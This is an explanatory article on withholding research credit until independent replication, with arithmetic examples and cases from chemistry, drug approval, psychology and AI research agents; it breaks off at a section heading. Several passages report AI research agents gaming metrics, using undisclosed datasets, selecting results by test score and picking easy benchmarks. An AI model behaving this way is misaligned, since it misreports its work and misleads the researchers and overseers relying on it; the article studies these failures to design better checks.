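# Independent replication as a delayed reward for research claims

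## What it means to make research credit wait for replication

Replication-gated reward is a rule under which a research claim earns its credit only after someone other than its authors has obtained the same result. Usually, a journal accepts a paper, a hiring committee counts it, and a funder renews the grant before anyone else tries to replicate the result, if anyone does. Under the gated rule, the paper would earn nothing, or only part of its full credit, until an independent check confirmed the result. The rule can apply to a human scientist or to an AI research agent, a system built on a language model that picks, runs and writes up experiments with little supervision.

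### Claims, credit and proxies

A claim is one specific, checkable statement, such as "method A beats method B by two points on test T". Papers usually contain several claims, and one can hold up while another fails, so it makes more sense to hold back credit for each claim until it is replicated than to hold back credit for the whole paper. Even a claim this short is ambiguous, because it could be about one program that implements method A or about the idea behind the program. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026), which audits how automated research systems rank ideas, treats a good score from one program as support for reusing that code, but calls for results from newly written implementations before promoting the idea. Anyone who rewards a claim has to decide whether the reward is for the program or the idea.

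Credit is whatever the claimant gets for the claim. For a person, that means publication, money or promotion, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes credit as the basis for everything in research from hiring to reputation. For an AI agent, credit can be training reward, the number that a training algorithm uses to make the behaviour that produced it more or less likely.

Nobody can observe a claim's value on the day it is announced, so employers, funders and AI developers reward proxies that can be measured quickly, such as acceptance at a conference, a benchmark score or a p-value below 0.05. Citation counts are a slower proxy. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call them deeply flawed because they miss what research does for society, the economy and the environment.

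### Three kinds of check

A check is any attempt by someone else to obtain the claimed result again. The replicator is the person, team or AI agent that makes the attempt. The simplest way to sort checks is by the evidence they use.

A reproduction uses the original data. The replicator may run the original code, rewrite it from the paper's description, or retrain the model on the same training data, and then check whether method A still leads by two points on test T. If it does, the reported number follows from the data and the procedure. The procedure may still be wrong. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) points out that rerunning code with an unnoticed error can produce the same wrong result again.

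A replication tests the same claim on evidence the original authors did not have, such as a new sample of people or a new test set collected by the same procedure as T. This test is harder to pass, and its outcome is harder to interpret. The National Academies warn that a single replication, whether it succeeds or fails, does not conclusively show whether the original result was correct.

A generalization test checks whether the claim holds in a different setting to which someone wants to extend it, for instance whether method A also wins in another language. It can be hard to distinguish from a replication. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, suggest asking whether a contrary result would lower confidence in the original claim. If it would, the study is a replication; if people would only conclude that the claim has limits, it is a generalization test. They add that the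 answer can change as knowledge grows. Otto Loewi, who received the 1936 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine, used frog hearts to show that a nerve acts by releasing a chemical. Later attempts to repeat the experiment failed, including his own, until researchers realised that he had used winter frogs and the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts show the effect much less clearly. A strict replication requirement would have denied him credit for a correct result, because everyone involved thought the failed attempts were replications.

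Fields use "reproduction" and "replication" in conflicting ways. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, sorted the literature into authors who draw no distinction, authors who use "reproduce" for checks on the same data and "replicate" for checks on new data, and authors who do the reverse. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, used the reversed definitions until it swapped them, as described in its *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). ACM still awards its "Results Replicated" badge when an independent group rebuilds the work from scratch, but under the definition based on data, a rebuild that uses the original data is a reproduction. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that some of the organisation's own "Reproducibility Projects"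 collected new data and so were replications in the usual sense. The term "replication-gated reward" also uses "replication" loosely, to mean whichever check the rule requires.

The choice of check affects who gets credit. SCORE, a large US-funded programme, tested published claims from the social and behavioural sciences in several ways. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 74% of 143 papers reproduced at least approximately, while 49% of 164 papers replicated. It also reports that SCORE's measures of credibility were only weakly related to one another.

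### From announcement to payment

Suppose a team announces that method A beats method B by two points on test T. The payer writes down the claim and what result would count as replicating it, perhaps a lead of at least one point on a new test set. It then holds the credit in escrow, setting it aside until the claim meets that criterion. Next, it finds a replicator with no stake in the result, who collects the new test set, runs both methods and reports the gap. Someone compares the report with the criterion, and the payer releases the credit if the criterion is met and keeps it otherwise.

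Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose an automated version for a market in which AI agents sell their findings. When a finding starts to earn royalties, a smart contract (a program that moves money once a set condition is met) locks some of the revenue in escrow, and the market offers a bounty to an independent laboratory for repeating the experiment. If the laboratory replicates the finding, the contract releases the locked revenue. If it fails to, the market notifies everyone whose work builds on the finding.

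The reward could be paid for a false result if the replicator agrees with the claimant to confirm it and split the proceeds. The proposed safeguard is to assign replicators by lot and hide the claimant's identity from them. The reward could also be paid for a made-up outcome, because a smart contract cannot verify what happened in a laboratory, and a person or an agent who enters the outcome by hand can invent it. The proposed remedy is to use instruments that cryptographically sign their own raw measurements.

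### Why prompt payment invites gaming

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. People whose living depends on a score will raise it in the easiest way they can, which often doesn't improve what the score was meant to track.

In research the routes are familiar. Someone who needs a significant result can try several analyses and report the one that worked. A team that needs a benchmark lead can tune method A for a month and method B for an afternoon. An independent check on new evidence is harder to fool, because tricks that fit the original data mostly fail to carry over to data that the claimant never touched. (The unfair tuning would carry over, unless the replicator also tuned method B properly.)

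AI agents make the problem worse in two ways. First, they increase the volume of hypotheses. Tomašev and colleagues expect the cost of producing another hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physically testing it stays roughly the same. Second, a training algorithm receives only the amount of an agent's reward, not how the agent got it, so it reinforces a trick as readily as a discovery, and the agent learns to exploit the flaws in the proxy. Models already do this to some extent. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 language models research tasks without any instruction to cheat, and the models gamed the metric in 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks, compared with 2.9% on narrow ones.

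Outsiders often lack the material to check what automated research agents produce. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% release their code but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and changing it changes the score. An agent's claim may rest on a weak baseline or on the best of many attempts.

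### Three ways to schedule the payment

The strictest design withholds all reward until replication succeeds. Tomašev and colleagues use this design in one part of their market, where an agent that originates a hypothesis collects royalties only after a laboratory validates it. False claims then earn almost nothing, but honest researchers need income while they wait, and laboratory work needs money up front. For theoretical work with a distant payoff, they suggest letting investors buy shares in an idea's future reward, which pays the researcher early and moves the risk to the investor.

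Under a milder design, researchers receive part of the credit when they announce a claim and the rest after it is successfully replicated. The royalty escrow described above works this way.

Another option is to give the full reward immediately and take it back if replication fails, which is called clawback. (Cancelling a reward before it is given is called malus.) The claimant doesn't have to wait, but whoever gave the reward must recover it from someone who may have already spent it, used it to change jobs or, if the claimant is an AI agent, learned from it.

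### A thousand claims

In an example with invented numbers, researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 300 are true. Their tests detect a real effect 80% of the time (a power of 0.8), so the researchers announce 240 true claims. Of the 700 false claims, 5% test positive by chance, so they also announce 35 false ones. Of the 275 claims they announce, 87% are true.

Suppose instead that researchers get credit when they announce a claim, and that gaming pushes the false-positive rate up to 30%. They still announce 240 true claims, but they also announce 210 false ones, so the share of true claims drops to 53%. Total announcements rise from 275 to 450, which looks like an improvement on any proxy that counts papers.

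Finally, suppose an independent replicator checks each of the 450 claims once, with a 90% chance of confirming a true claim and a 5% chance of wrongly confirming a false one.

| Situation | True claims credited | False claims credited | Share true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest testing, credit at announcement | 240 | 35 | 87% |
| Gaming, credit at announcement | 240 | 210 | 53% |
| Gaming, credit after one check | 216 | about 10 | 95% |

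Passing the check multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.05, or 18. But the check also misses 24 true claims, which therefore get no credit. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad the gaming was. With gaming, the check removes about 200 false claims, but with honest testing it would have removed only about 33 and still missed 24 true ones, which is not obviously worth 275 checks.

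The effect on incentives may matter more than the filtering. If credit comes at announcement, gaming raises a false idea's chance of earning credit from 5% to 30%. If credit waits for replication, gaming raises that chance from 0.25% to 1.5%, so the gain from gaming is one twentieth as large.

Withholding all credit until replication gives an announced false claim an average of 5% of the full credit and a true claim 90%. Granting half the credit at the start raises these averages to 52.5% and 95%. Granting all of it at the start and recovering it after half of failed replications gives the same two averages, so clawback matches full withholding only if recovery always succeeds.

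It is hard to tell how far real research is from these numbers. In the example, 50% of the claims pass the check after gaming and 79% after honest testing. SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found a rate of 49.3% across its 164 papers. This doesn't show that those fields are gamed as much as in the example, because half of the announced claims would also pass if perfectly honest researchers tested unlikely claims, of which about 66 in every 1,000 were true.

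### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The 5% rate of false passes assumes that the replicator's mistakes are independent of the claimant's. A replicator that reruns the same faulty code, or that is a copy of the AI system that made the claim, may well repeat the error. If half of the false claims passed, the gate would credit 105 of them alongside the 216 true ones, and 67% of credited claims would be true instead of 95%.

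The example also assumes that every check ends in a clear yes or no. In practice, people disagree about verdicts. The SCORE replication study applied 13 criteria for success and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, depending on the criterion. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) trains agents by rewarding them for re-implementing published work at a smaller scale. It calls this task "inherently non-verifiable" and relies on a judge that uses a rubric written by a model.

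Someone has to pay for 450 checks. That may be realistic for claims about software. It is less realistic in drug development, where Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing one new drug to market, or in particle physics, where a test may need a facility that takes years to build.

The wait for credit also has to be short enough to be practical. In pure mathematics or theoretical physics, decades can pass between an idea and its validation or use, and a researcher can't sustain a career that long without reward. Even much shorter delays make it harder for a learning system to connect a reward with the action that earned it.

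Finally, the example uses the same 1,000 claims for every version of the rule. Researchers who know that credit will depend on replication could choose claims that are safer, narrower or quicker for someone else to confirm. The share of credited claims that are true could then stay at 95%, or even rise, while the claims became less worth knowing.

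## Fields that already require replication before credit

Since 1921, the organic chemistry journal *Organic Syntheses* has published detailed instructions for making compounds only after chemists in an editor's laboratory have repeated the procedure. Drug regulators have long required companies to show a result twice before selling a product. Other fields have only proposed or tried such rules.

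### A journal that repeats every procedure

*Instructions for Authors* (Danheiser, 2025) sets out the journal's current rules. The checkers must complete at least two successful runs of each step, one on exactly the authors' scale. Their yield (the product obtained as a share of the theoretical maximum) should generally be no more than about 5% below the authors'. If something goes wrong, the editor asks the authors for advice, and the published article includes any changes the editor had to make. The article also reports the checkers' yields instead of the authors', so authors gain nothing by exaggerating theirs.

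The journal limits the cost of checking by generally refusing procedures in which any one reactant costs more than $500 per full-scale run. According to Shriner, Shriner and colleagues' history of the journal, checkers originally worked unpaid, and university departments and companies donated the chemicals. The products were worth more than the starting materials and went into the laboratories' research stocks. After 1975 the journal began paying student checkers an honorarium and reimbursing editors for their costs. Steps typically take hours or run overnight, so a short procedure that works probably needs days or weeks of laboratory time.

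The share of articles rejected for failed checks depends on the years counted. Depth-First's *Solving Organic Chemistry's Oldest Problem* (2013) cites an editorial by Danheiser that put it at about 12% in 1982–2005 and 3–5% more recently. *Reproducibility in Chemical Research* (Bergman and Danheiser, 2016) gives 7.5% for 2010–2016. *A Celebration of the Publication of the 100th Volume of Organic Syntheses* (Faul and Brummond, 2023) reports about 10% since 1982.

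These failures occur among unusually good candidates. The board screens a proposal and then reviews the full procedure before anyone checks it, and the authors know that the check is coming, so Bergman and Danheiser assume that the authors got the results they reported. The cause of failure is often a condition that nobody knew mattered. Faul and Brummond describe a reaction that failed in one laboratory with the purest zinc available, because it needed traces of lead that less pure zinc contains. Chemists now add a lead compound on purpose. A strict gate would have rejected a real effect, as with Loewi's frogs, but rejection is reasonable for a recipe, since a procedure that works only with one supplier's zinc is of little use to anyone else.

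The journal covers a very small part of chemistry. Faul and Brummond count about 7,000 reactions in its first hundred volumes, compared with about 150 million in SciFinder, a commercial database. The journal's contributors have often published the underlying chemistry elsewhere first, so they received most of their credit without waiting for replication.

### Two trials for a new drug

For a drug company, the equivalent of credit is permission to sell its drug. Eyewire's *FDA officially shifts to one trial standard for new drug approvals* traces the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) expectation of two trials to the 1960s. A company typically had to present two "adequate and well-controlled" trials with positive results, to guard against a drug succeeding once by luck. At the conventional 5% threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit in one trial and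 a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two independent trials.

The company pays for and is responsible for both trials. A second trial with new patients protects against chance, but it can have the same badly chosen outcome measure or weak comparison treatment as the first, so it is a weaker check than one by an outsider. According to the FDA, late-stage trials take one to four years, although a company can run two at once. If a trial fails, the company can abandon the drug or pay for another attempt. If it ran four trials and showed only the successes, a useless drug would have about a 1 in 276 chance of producing two, so the regulator needs to see the failed trials as well.

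Two trials have not been legally required since 1997, when Congress allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. Eyes On Eyecare's *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs* (2026) cites a 2022 analysis in which more than half of the new drugs approved in 2020 had only one pivotal trial, the kind on which an approval mainly rests. Drugs for cancer and rare diseases were the most likely to be approved on one trial, according to AJMC, a managed-care publication, so the FDA's later shift to a single-trial standard mostly affects drugs for common diseases.

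That change came in February 2026, when the head of the FDA and the director of its biologics centre announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) lists what can count as confirmation: mechanistic science, data from a related use of the drug, animal models, information from similar drugs, real-world evidence or a second trial. Only a second trial is clearly a replication. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former FDA officials objected to how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

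The agency has since revised its draft guidance. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) lists what the FDA will weigh, including the quality of the single trial, the strength of the other evidence, the seriousness of the disease and whether a second trial would be ethical and feasible. The two-trial requirement is thus becoming a case-by-case judgement. According to Eyewire's summary, Prasad and Makary argue that better scientific methods and wider sources of data have made the second trial outdated as a standard requirement.

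### Confirmation as part of the paper

In *No publication without confirmation* (2017), Mogil and Macleod proposed a new type of paper for animal studies of treatments. Researchers would explore freely, without having to reach statistical significance in each experiment. Before publication, an independent laboratory would run one large confirmatory study to a protocol fixed in advance, with blinding, randomisation and a threshold of P < 0.01 instead of the usual 0.05.

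In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, passing the check multiplied the odds that a claim was true by 18. If the stricter threshold cut the false-pass rate from 5% to 1% and a true claim still had a 90% chance of passing, the multiplier would be 90. Mogil and Macleod estimate that the sample would have to be about six times as large. For treatments close to human use, they would add a generalization test across several sites, with animals of different ages, strains and states of health.

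Mogil and Macleod suggest that specialist laboratories, shared facilities or consortia run the confirmatory studies in return for authorship, fees or both. Government funders and industry would pay, and the two argue that these funders already lose billions on clinical trials based on weak evidence. They expect the savings to exceed the cost, but they report no test of the scheme. They also don't make clear what happens to a paper whose confirmatory study fails. Their title implies that it stays unpublished, yet they hope that laboratories with less to gain from a positive result will publish more negative results.

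*Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* (2026) places the confirmatory study before clinical trials. A team could then publish its animal results immediately, and the confirmatory study would affect only whether the treatment moves on to human trials.

### Two attempts in psychology

In *The pipeline project*, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues (2016) tried replicating findings before publication. The psychologist Eric Uhlmann and his collaborators volunteered all ten of their findings about moral judgement that were unpublished as of August 2014. One finding was that people think worse of a customer who leaves the full tip in pennies than of one who leaves less money in notes. Twenty-five research groups then each repeated between three and ten of the studies.

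Six of the ten findings passed every criterion. One replicated with a significantly smaller effect, one replicated in the original culture but not outside it, and two found no support. Requiring findings to pass every criterion would have withheld credit for the last four. The studies were simple, and the original authors had picked replicators with suitable expertise and participants, so poor execution or the wrong participants are less likely to explain the failures.

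The combined replications had between 1,542 and 3,647 participants per finding, at least 5.8 times as many as the largest original study, which had 265. Schweinsberg and Uhlmann told Retraction Watch that they managed this on a limited budget thanks to the enthusiasm of their coordinators and collaborators. That much enthusiasm may be hard to find for routine replications. The journal accepted the paper in October 2015, 14 months after the cutoff date for the list of findings. The paper reported failures and successes alike, so nobody's credit depended on the results. The project therefore tested whether replication before publication is feasible, but not how researchers behave when they stand to lose by it.

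In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko and colleagues, 2023), four laboratories took 16 newly discovered effects, confirmed each one in a large study and then all repeated it. They reported that 86% of the replication attempts succeeded, compared with about half in earlier projects, and that effects repeated by a different laboratory were on average 97% of their original size. They attributed the high success rate to large samples, openness about methods and preregistration (recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data).

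*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in September 2024. Critics had found that the team had not preregistered the analyses behind its main conclusion, although the paper stated that it had. The editors also concluded that the researchers had chosen outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, had misdescribed what the project was originally designed to test and had reported some results incompletely. The researchers accepted that the preregistration statement was wrong but disputed other criticisms. The 86% figure therefore can't support the case for replication before publication. Even without these problems, the study could not have shown which practice produced the high rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working as usual.

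### Publishing first and replicating what attracts interest

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, argue that checking everything before publication wastes effort, because other researchers never use much of what is published. They simulated a research community that searches a grid of possible effects, few of which are real. Each experiment can miss a real effect or find one that isn't there.

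Lewandowsky and Oberauer simulate a research community that follows one of two policies. Under the first, researchers repeat every positive result and publish only those that hold up. Under the second, they publish positive results immediately, and the community repeats only the ones that attract interest. The simulation assigns interest according to the citation counts of psychology papers, most of which attract little attention. Publishing first used fewer experiments relative to what the community learned under a range of assumptions, including when theories guided the search for effects.

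In the earlier example of 1,000 claims with gaming, researchers announced 450, of which 240 were true. Suppose that 10% of the announced claims attract interest, whether or not they are true. Checking only those takes 45 replications instead of 450, and either policy confirms about 22 true claims that people care about. Including the 1,000 original studies, the total falls from 1,450 studies to 1,045, a saving of 28%. Being selective saves more when replications are larger than the original studies. If each replication takes six times the resources of an original study, as Mogil and Macleod's sample sizes suggest, the saving rises to 66%.

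The saving leaves 405 unchecked claims in print, 189 of them false. Lewandowsky and Oberauer's conclusion depends on these doing little harm, which is plausible if nobody reads them but less so when people use the literature in bulk. *Raw Data as the Verification Layer* (2026) warns that many retracted chemistry papers remain in the databases used to train AI models, and a model can learn from a false result even if no chemist found it interesting.

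The policy also needs someone to carry out the later replications. Sholl (2026), in *Examination of Replicate Syntheses of Metal Organic Frameworks*, looked for repeat syntheses of 130 porous crystalline materials and found none reported for 83% of them, 11 to 17 years after their first publication. Some of those materials may not have deserved further attention, and some chemists may have repeated a synthesis without reporting it. Still, ordinary publishing doesn't ensure that anyone tries to replicate an interesting claim.

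Another assumption, which matters more for a reward rule, is that the simulated researchers don't change their behaviour in response to the policy. Withholding credit is attractive mainly because it makes gaming less rewarding. The simulation compares the two policies only as filters, so it can't measure whether withholding credit deters gaming.

The argument is also about publication, which doesn't have to bring full credit. A journal could publish a claim immediately while a funder or employer splits the reward, as in the milder design described earlier. The payer would then need a rule for choosing which claims to check, and unchecked claims would earn only the first part.

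### Priority and the risk of being overtaken

Scientists share results early, even though rivals could use them, partly because the first to announce a discovery gets the credit. If credit came only after replication, a team that announced early would give competitors its idea before receiving any credit. A rival with faster access to a replicator might then get its version confirmed first. The safest choice would be to say nothing until the replication was complete, so requiring replication before credit could make research more secretive.

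Mogil and Macleod reply that priority could date from the day the original researchers and the confirming laboratory agree on an experimental plan. This would protect a team while the study runs, but not while the team is still looking for a laboratory, and well-connected researchers would probably find one sooner.

A dated public deposit removes that dependence. The team posts its claim, data and methods, and the payer promises the credit to the earliest deposit that later passes a check. A rival who confirms the same claim sooner can earn a replicator's fee but cannot take the discoverer's share. A sealed deposit would protect priority equally well, but a public one also lets other researchers use the result while they wait for the check.

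The scheme encourages people to file claims early and in bulk. In the example, someone who deposited all 1,000 ideas without testing any would hold priority over all 300 true ones and could wait for others to do the work. Requiring data with each deposit would stop people from filing with no testing at all. A fee that the depositor loses if the claim fails would discourage other bulk filing, but it would also discourage poorer laboratories and anyone with a risky idea.

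A deposit also doesn't stop rivals from using the public result to reach the next one first. If the follow-up is quicker to check than the original, they may be rewarded before the team whose work they built on. A deposit doesn't provide a salary either, so a researcher whose contract ends in two years gains little from secure priority over a claim that takes three years to replicate.

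## What rerunning, repeating and extending a study each detect

Anyone who withholds credit until a claim is checked still has to choose which check to require. Each check keeps some or all of the original study, and a fault in a part it keeps will usually affect the new result too. Rerunning the original code keeps everything. Rewriting the code from the paper replaces the program, retraining with new random seeds replaces the chance effects of one training run, and collecting new test data replaces the evidence. Moving to a new setting changes the task or the population as well.

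The table applies this idea to the claim that method A beats method B by two points on test T. It shows whether each check would expose each fault, assuming that the replicator only compares results and doesn't check the code for mistakes.

| Fault | Rerun the authors' code | Rewrite the code from the paper | Retrain with new seeds | New test data | New setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
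| Invented numbers | Yes, unless the data are invented too | Yes, unless the data are invented too | Yes, unless the data are invented too | Only if the claim is false | Only if the claim is false |
| Best of many seeds | No | Usually | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Test data leaked into training | No | Sometimes | No | Usually | Usually |
| Weak baseline | No | Only if the replicator tunes B | No | No | Only if the replicator tunes B |
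| Flawed metric | No | No | No | No | Only with a different metric |
| Tuning to one benchmark | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Dependence on one analysis choice | No | If the paper leaves the choice open | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |

### Rerunning the authors' code

Rerunning is good at finding numbers that no run produced. If a team made up the two-point lead but released working code and real data, the rerun will give a different gap. If the team made up the data as well, the rerun will confirm the claim. A replication on new data can even confirm a made-up lead, if method A happens to be better.

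For the reproducibility part of SCORE, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, looked for the data and code behind 600 papers and obtained both for only 20.3%. When they had both, 75.0% of the papers they tested reproduced precisely and 88.1% reproduced at least approximately, with every statistic within 15% of the original and every p-value within 0.05. Even with these high rates, many of the claims could still be false, because a rerun exactly repeats any data leakage or lucky random seed in the original.

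How much a rerun checks also depends on whether it starts from the raw data or the final dataset. The Institute for Replication, which organises independent checks of published studies, had 67 teams examine 64 articles from the journal *Psychological Science*. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports that 58.2% of articles were fully reproducible from the authors' final dataset but only 28.4% from the raw data. To produce a final dataset, authors exclude participants, construct variables and clean the entries, and a rerun that starts there does not check those decisions. Missing files probably explain much of the gap, since the raw data were fully available for only 46.3% of articles.

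The teams also looked for mistakes, which is more useful than only checking that the numbers match. About 63% of articles had a coding error or a reporting inconsistency. In 40.5% of those, or about a quarter of all the articles, at least one problem could affect the estimates or their interpretation. Of 50 preregistered articles, 42 departed from their plans, and 17 of those disclosed none of the departures. A rerun can't reveal an undisclosed departure, because the released code runs the analysis that the authors switched to, so someone has to compare the code with the plan.

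### Rewriting the code from the paper

Writing a new program from the paper exposes faults that the paper doesn't describe. If the original program loads extra training examples that the paper never mentions, rerunning it gives the published score, but the new program probably doesn't.

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) found mismatches of this kind in two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They gave each system an artificial pattern-recognition task and randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method tested on those labels would be unlikely to score much above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs. In those runs and two others, it had used a subsample of the supplied data or generated its own dataset, and its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory used a subsample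 in one run and a synthetic dataset in another, and disclosed neither.

Rerunning the agent's code on its own dataset would give 100% again, but a replicator who wrote new code from the paper and loaded the supplied data would get 80% or less.

Press coverage described the behaviour more strongly than the paper did. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, which relays a report in *Science*, Shah told a research integrity conference that the agents had fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected, and had run an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. The paper documents undisclosed datasets but no scores invented without an experiment. It reports no sign that either system trained on the test data or deliberately chose flattering metrics.

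Attempts to reproduce a result fail more often when the code has to be rewritten than when it can be rerun. When Miske and colleagues had the data but not the code, 43.2% of papers reproduced precisely and 72.9% at least approximately. When they also had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources, the rates fell to 11.0% and 38.1%. Those papers were not necessarily worse, since a replicator working from a prose description has to guess at steps it leaves out and can also make new mistakes.

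### Retraining with new seeds

Suppose methods A and B are equally good, and A's score varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of one point. A team that trains A with 20 seeds can expect its best run to score about 1.9 points above A's average. If the team compares that run with B's average, A will appear to lead by nearly two points. Rerunning the code with the same seed gives the same lead. Averaging A's scores over five new seeds would give a lead close to zero, with a standard error of about 0.45 points.

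AI agents can make this kind of selection automatically. Luo and colleagues took sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversed the order of their test scores so that the worst experiment had the best one. They left the training and validation scores unchanged. Validation data are for comparing versions of a model during development, and test data are for one final measurement. Before the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the lowest-ranked experiment as the most promising. Afterwards it chose that experiment 49% of the time because of its new test score. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

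Retraining with new seeds removes only the part of this bias that comes from luck in a particular training run. An agent may also have chosen a design because it happens to suit the questions in test T, and the design will still suit those questions after retraining.

### Collecting new test data

Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, but a tenth of the test questions were in its training set and it has memorised the answers. It will score 73%. Rerunning the code and retraining with new seeds will both give 73% again, because the same questions are still in the training set. On new questions, the score falls to 70%.

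Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, collected reports of leakage affecting 294 papers in 17 fields. They also re-examined studies that used machine learning to predict civil wars. Once they corrected the errors, complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method.

New data don't help if the replicator runs them through the same faulty procedure. For instance, a program that fills in missing values using the training and test records together will also leak information from the new test records into training. To prevent this, the replicator has to freeze the model before the new data enter the program.

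Reading the code can take less work as a way to find a leak. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to audit 200 projects, half of which had leakage, some of it planted. With only the finished paper, the auditor was right 45.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the code and the logs of the agent's work, it was right 80.0% of the time. It caught 83% of the leaky projects but also flagged 22% of the clean ones. If one project in ten had a leak, then among 1,000 projects this auditor would flag 83 correctly and 198 wrongly. The audit is therefore useful for choosing which projects to examine more closely, but too inaccurate to determine who gets credit.

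New test data can also lower a score when nobody has made a mistake. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy, but their ranking stayed largely the same. Claims that one method beats another would therefore usually have passed a test on the new photographs, even though claims that a model reaches a particular accuracy would have failed. The team suggested that the drop came from slightly harder photographs, not from years of tuning to the old test set.

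### Unfair comparisons and convenient benchmarks

Repeating a study on new data doesn't correct an unfair comparison. If the original authors barely tuned method B, the replicator has to tune it properly, which may take more work than the rest of the check.

Repeating a study on new data also fails to expose a flawed metric. Suppose test T marks an answer as correct whenever it contains the right keyword. A method that lists every plausible keyword will score highly on any new set of questions marked the same way. To expose the fault, the replicator has to measure success differently, for example by asking people to grade a sample of the answers.

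Changing the setting is most useful when the original benchmark was conveniently chosen. Luo and colleagues asked The AI Scientist v2 to pick from 20 benchmarks, which they had secretly sorted into five levels of difficulty. When the system could see the best existing score on each benchmark, 47.1% of its choices came from the easiest level, compared with 18.0% when it couldn't. Repeating a study with new questions for the same easy benchmark would still rely on that choice. Testing the method on a harder benchmark would show whether it works more widely.

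### Why a matching number is weak evidence

Some results depend on a reasonable choice of method, such as which participants to exclude. To find out how much such choices matter, other people have to analyse the same data in their own way. SCORE did this for 100 studies, with at least five analysts testing one claim from each. Aczel and colleagues (2026) found that 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*). Only 34% came within 0.05 of a standard deviation of the original result. If a payer let one reanalysis decide each claim, roughly a quarter of claims would lose their credit, many of them because of a reasonable disagreement about method.

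Results are similar in economics and political science. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) computationally reproduced more than 85% of claims, but only 72% of statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction in their robustness checks.

Choices that a paper's description of its method leaves open can change the result considerably. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, had AI agents reproduce a 2022 study of metal-poor stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study reported that the stars spread over about 2.7 kiloparsecs (one kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). Its description of the method didn't specify which stars to include, whether to leave out the sky near the galactic plane, or whether to correct a known offset in the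 measurements used to calculate distances. With three options for the first choice and two for each of the others, there were twelve defensible analyses, which gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs. Only one gave about 2.70.

A replicator who tried analyses until one matched, and reported only that one, would have announced a successful reproduction. The same search could have made a wrong number seem confirmed. If the twelve answers were evenly spaced, they would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so any value in the range would be within about 3% of at least one of them. The earlier example of 1,000 claims assumed that only 5% of false claims pass. When a replicator can search for a match, false claims pass nearly as often as true ones, so a pass barely changes the odds that a claim is true.

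Wang and colleagues guarded against this by fixing all twelve analyses in advance and comparing the results with the published value only at the end. The original paper mentioned the offset correction used in the matching analysis, but the agents didn't recognise that it mattered for this calculation until they saw its effect. A payer can take the same precaution by agreeing the analysis beforehand and, where possible, hiding the published number from the replicator.

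The payer should also specify which claim it is rewarding. All of the agents' initial attempts reproduced the original study's finding that metal-poor stars are concentrated towards the galactic centre, so that claim was much more secure than the figure of 2.7 kiloparsecs. The experiment covers only one number from one paper, and it would be hard to repeat exactly because the manuscript still has blanks for the AI models' names and settings. In the manuscript's wider audit, 11 of 13 papers in *Nature* had an ambiguity that left more than one way to get from the data to the result, which suggests that the problem is common, at least in astronomy.

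### The price of a stronger check

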